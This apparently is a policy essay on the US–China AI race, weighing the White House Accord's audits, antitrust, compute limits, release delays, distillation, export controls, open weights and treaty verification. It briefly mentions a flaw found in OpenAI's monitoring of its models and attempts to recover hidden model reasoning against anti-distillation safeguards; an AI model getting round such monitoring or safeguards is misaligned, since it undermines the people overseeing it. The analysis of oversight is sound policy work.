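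The White House also acted informally after Anthropic's Mythos raised fears of cyberattacks, creating what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes as a de facto system of prior approval for frontier models. Such a system can delay a launch, but the company can keep training a stronger model while it waits for approval.

### The Accord and the case for audits

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company promised four layers of checks: controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The Accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish what the auditors find.

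Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race. A company that passes every audit still gains as much as before from finishing a month ahead of its rivals, so the three labs in the model keep using half their compute for capability research. The Accord mentions that its commitments might later become law. Gan thinks this would make the checks binding but still let each company decide how fast to move.

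Audits could still lower the risk without slowing anyone down. By Gan's figures, if all three labs doubled safety research from 5 to 10 percent of their compute, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent, even though the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 59 percent. But the Accord sets no minimum for safety research, so this reduction depends on auditors persuading companies to do much more than they promised.

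Gan's model may also understate what an auditor can do, because it counts safety effort only as computing power. Finding a flaw like the one METR and Redwood Research discovered in OpenAI's monitoring takes little computing power and could prevent a serious accident. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well this kind of oversight works.

An audit's value depends on whether a bad result blocks the model's release, because otherwise the auditor has only given advice. If a bad result does block release, and every company faces the same test, the audit also works as a delay that all of them share.

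### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a pact to delay better AI models could look like such an agreement. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection to qualifying joint ventures and the development of standards. Courts must weigh the benefits of these activities against the harm to competition instead of condemning them outright.

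Gan distinguishes a limit on research pace from an agreement on prices or output. A lab that did less research would have more computing power to serve customers with its existing models, but those customers would wait longer for better ones. Gan's model does not include prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would be better off.

An antitrust exemption would not be enough if each company could profit by breaking the agreement, as in Gan's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that watch each other can sometimes keep to a common pace without a court to enforce it. An exemption would therefore be most useful if companies also had to reveal how capable their unreleased models were. But three leading companies that could set the pace together might also try to stop a fourth from catching up. Congress could avoid both problems by setting the limit itself.

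The leading companies already cooperate against a common rival. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up an industry mechanism to counter distillation, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). This is easier to agree on than slowing down, because it protects all three from outsiders, whereas slowing down would require each to give up a chance to beat the other two.

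### Would American regulation hand China the lead?

David Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). If that is right, a rule that delayed American developers by a year could lose them the lead. But rules differ greatly in how much delay they would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America's advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and argues that safety regulation would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That is plausible for a duty to publish a safety framework, but much less so for a limit on compute.

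ChinaTalk examined stronger measures in December 2026. Its starting point is that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following. It reaches the second figure in three steps:

- **Compute.** The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that America's 16-fold advantage in computing power should be worth about 13 months.
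- **Distillation.** IFP used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model to estimate how much of that lead Chinese developers recover by training on American models' outputs. Its answer is about 6.5 months, or half.
- **Other ways of following.** A developer that waits a few months can buy the same datasets and training environments far more cheaply. It can also learn from published research, gossip and stolen secrets. ChinaTalk therefore thinks fast-following as a whole is worth slightly more than 6.5 months.

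Adding that to the observed gap gives 13 to 14 months, but this sum is uncertain. If we include the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models, the true gap is eight or nine months, so a 13-month advantage from compute would leave only four or five months for fast-following to explain.

The size of today's gap does not settle the policy question, which depends on how large the gap would be if America slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, data and researchers from those it derives from the United States. An American slowdown would not affect the homegrown capabilities, but it would give China fewer new American models and methods to learn from.

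#### If Washington limited compute

ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American developers' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, would erase a good part of their lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so losing a large share of their chips would set them back less than one might expect.

If 16 times the compute (four doublings) is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The table applies that rate to cuts in American compute as a rough estimate. It gives two versions because nobody knows whether fast-following would still recover half the lead or a fixed 6.5 months.

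| Share of American compute given up | Lead from compute alone (months) | Lead if followers recover half | Lead if followers recover 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

So the lead would probably survive a moderate cut, but might not survive a severe one. Gan's common rule is far more severe than anything in the table, since it would cut the share of compute used for capability research from 50 to 0.06 percent. ChinaTalk's conclusion is a good answer to people who oppose any slowdown, but it does not show that America could safely adopt Gan's rule alone.

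#### If Washington delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, developers can keep building but must hold new models longer for testing. If fast-following is worth six months to China and American companies wait an extra six months before each release, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The gap between released models might shrink at first, but ChinaTalk thinks the true gap, which includes unreleased models, would probably hold and might even widen.

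A common delay would also ease the rivalry among American companies. If they all had to wait, none would fall behind the others by testing longer.

Some information would still get out. According to Epoch AI, a breakthrough at one laboratory can encourage others to try the same thing, even if they know few of the details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. A delay would postpone this kind of imitation, but rumours and departing employees could prompt it sooner.

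A more serious problem is that a release delay doesn't slow the growth of capability, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. Companies could use their unreleased models to build stronger ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities also make it harder for rivals to trust one another enough to slow down. A delay that protects America's lead over China could therefore make the race between American companies harder to control, unless the government or an auditor can see the companies' unreleased models.

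### How much do Chinese developers gain from distillation?

Both of ChinaTalk's results depend on how much Chinese developers learn from American models. Distillation has become more valuable as American companies have moved to reinforcement learning, because a developer that copies the results avoids much of the computation. American companies now use more than half their computing power for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

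The activity is large. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had linked more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of which it attributed to Alibaba. These are Anthropic's own judgements about its competitors. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it credits to changes in the model's architecture.

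The number of messages does not measure how much they helped. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, but a model already close to the frontier has less to gain from such training. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese developers' published research contains genuine innovations.

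The three estimates of distillation's overall effect are also closer to one estimate than to three independent ones. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both rely on IFP's figure. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan has also written for IFP.

#### What happened when American companies fought back

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 percent less data as a result. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's measures might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. Risking that revenue is better evidence of concern than a speech, although the measures also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

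The measures may already be slowing Chinese developers. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of safeguards against distillation. This is the most direct evidence that Chinese progress depends on access to American models, but it comes from one anonymous source and concerns one delayed product.

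Several things could weaken the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning gives little protection against distillation in programming work, because the customer still sees the code and the steps the model takes to write it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that one successful distiller can also help other Chinese developers, who can then distil from its model. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

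If the safeguards hold, IFP's estimate implies that Chinese models' lag should gradually grow from about six months to about a year. But new chip controls took effect at almost the same time, so a longer lag in 2027 would not prove the estimate right.

### What export controls do to each race

Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department has required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already provide these services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The department will decide on applications case by case.

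Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that chips rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If compute doubles every 3.25 months, losing a quarter of it would set China back by only about six weeks on average, but the effect would vary widely between companies. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. If it loses them all, it expects the interval between its major models to stretch from six months to a year or more, a person with knowledge of its operations said in The Business Times. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

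The controls could therefore leave fewer companies in China's own commercial race. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need to keep producing new models to raise money. If some of them fail, most of the formal models of racing would predict that the survivors race less. Until then, a company running out of money has a strong reason to skip tests.

The controls hardly affect China's race to adopt AI. The founder of an education technology firm said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that very few Chinese companies that build applications train their own specialised models. Application builders can keep using the models they have.

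Critics argue that the controls backfire in the long run by pushing China to make its own chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says that the controls bought time but also encouraged a separate Chinese technology industry. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, replies there that efficiency cannot replace computing power at the frontier. China is still some way from self-sufficiency. Only a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese company CXMT makes is usable, and about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

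Chip export controls probably slow Chinese developers now and give Beijing a stronger motive to escape the controls later. In Gan's two-country model, a follower that needs longer to catch up is easier to police, so the controls could make an agreement easier to enforce. But they also give Beijing less reason to trust a government that is cutting off its supply of chips.

Export controls can lengthen America's lead, but they do not make any American developer more careful. A company will spend the extra months on safety only if its American rivals do the same.

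### What if the companies published everything?

Gan found that open publication would slow the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so the contest for the prize would disappear. The hazard externality would also disappear, because each lab's research would move all of them forward together, and the lab would get only the same fraction of the benefit of its work as it bears of the danger. Removing the contest alone would leave capability research at 0.33 percent of compute, compared with 0.06 percent under the common rule.

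Real publication would fall well short of this, because labs could publish late to keep a head start or hold some research back. Foreign rivals would also read the findings, which Gan's model doesn't account for. ChinaTalk's reasoning suggests this would matter a great deal, because American developers keep much of their lead by giving Chinese developers less to learn from. Sharing only among American companies would avoid this problem in principle, but several companies would then have to guard the same secrets.

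#### Who gains from open weights?

Gan's result concerns research findings, whereas releasing a model's weights raises the separate question of who will misuse it. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that some people can get a similar model elsewhere. State hackers can steal or distil one, so withholding a model delays them less than it delays a small hospital that wants to check its own software.

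In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is equally useful to everyone, this is also how much an immediate release adds to each group's expected capability at that date. These are the results after one year with Commey's baseline rates:

| Group | λ per year | Average wait for a substitute | Still without one after a year |
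|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | About 13 months | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | About 17 months | 50% |
| Opportunistic misusers | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly 100% |

Release therefore helps opportunistic misusers most, defenders less, and the most capable attackers least. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much damage each group would do or prevent. Commey compared controlled access, early access for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy was best under some assumptions, and how often depended strongly on the ranges Commey chose. The model is more useful for identifying what a regulator should measure than for arguing for or against open weights.

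Early access works only if defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need three months on average, the public release comes after six months, and attackers find a substitute at Commey's rate for sophisticated adversaries. Early access then has about a 74 percent chance of working.

Chinese open-weight releases shorten the time that American developers can gain by withholding a model. If a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model six or seven months later, opportunistic misusers can download it. An American developer could make good use of those months by giving the model first to the people who maintain important software.

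### Would Beijing enforce an agreement, and would Washington believe it?

Beijing can order a Chinese developer to stop training without owning any of its shares, so state stakes add little to Beijing's power to enforce an agreement. They might help it detect violations, because a director appointed by a state shareholder could hear about a forbidden training run before a regulator did. But a city fund that reported the run would reduce the value of its own investment.

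State stakes could matter more for trust. If DeepSeek broke an agreement, American officials might find it hard to believe that the Chinese government knew nothing, even though the company's state investors can vote only about 0.4 percent of its shares. Beijing could also use a stake as an excuse to keep inspectors out, by claiming that the company's data centres held state secrets. Neither problem depends much on the size of the stake. A passive holding by the national pension fund could cause as much suspicion as a holding by a fund with a board seat.

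An agreement would therefore work better if it covered computing sites rather than companies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system in which governments ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. The compute limit would apply regardless of who owns the developer.

State-run programmes are a harder problem. A government that refuses to open its military data centres cannot prove that they contain no forbidden project, even if it is telling the truth. This applies to American military sites as much as to Chinese ones. Inspectors have one advantage, according to Barnett, because few researchers can advance the frontier and other countries might notice if the best of them disappeared into a secret programme.

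The two countries would also have to keep lowering the limit, or the agreement would soon allow the models it was meant to prevent. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today might therefore take between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 next year.

*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) documents that Beijing has often declined to join commitments that other countries drew up. In 2024, it did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention or endorse a plan for military AI at a summit in Seoul. The United States sometimes declines too, and both countries stayed out of a joint declaration on military AI in early 2026. China's own proposals stress national sovereignty and dealings between states. A treaty negotiated directly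 with Washington would fit that preference, but letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would conflict with it.
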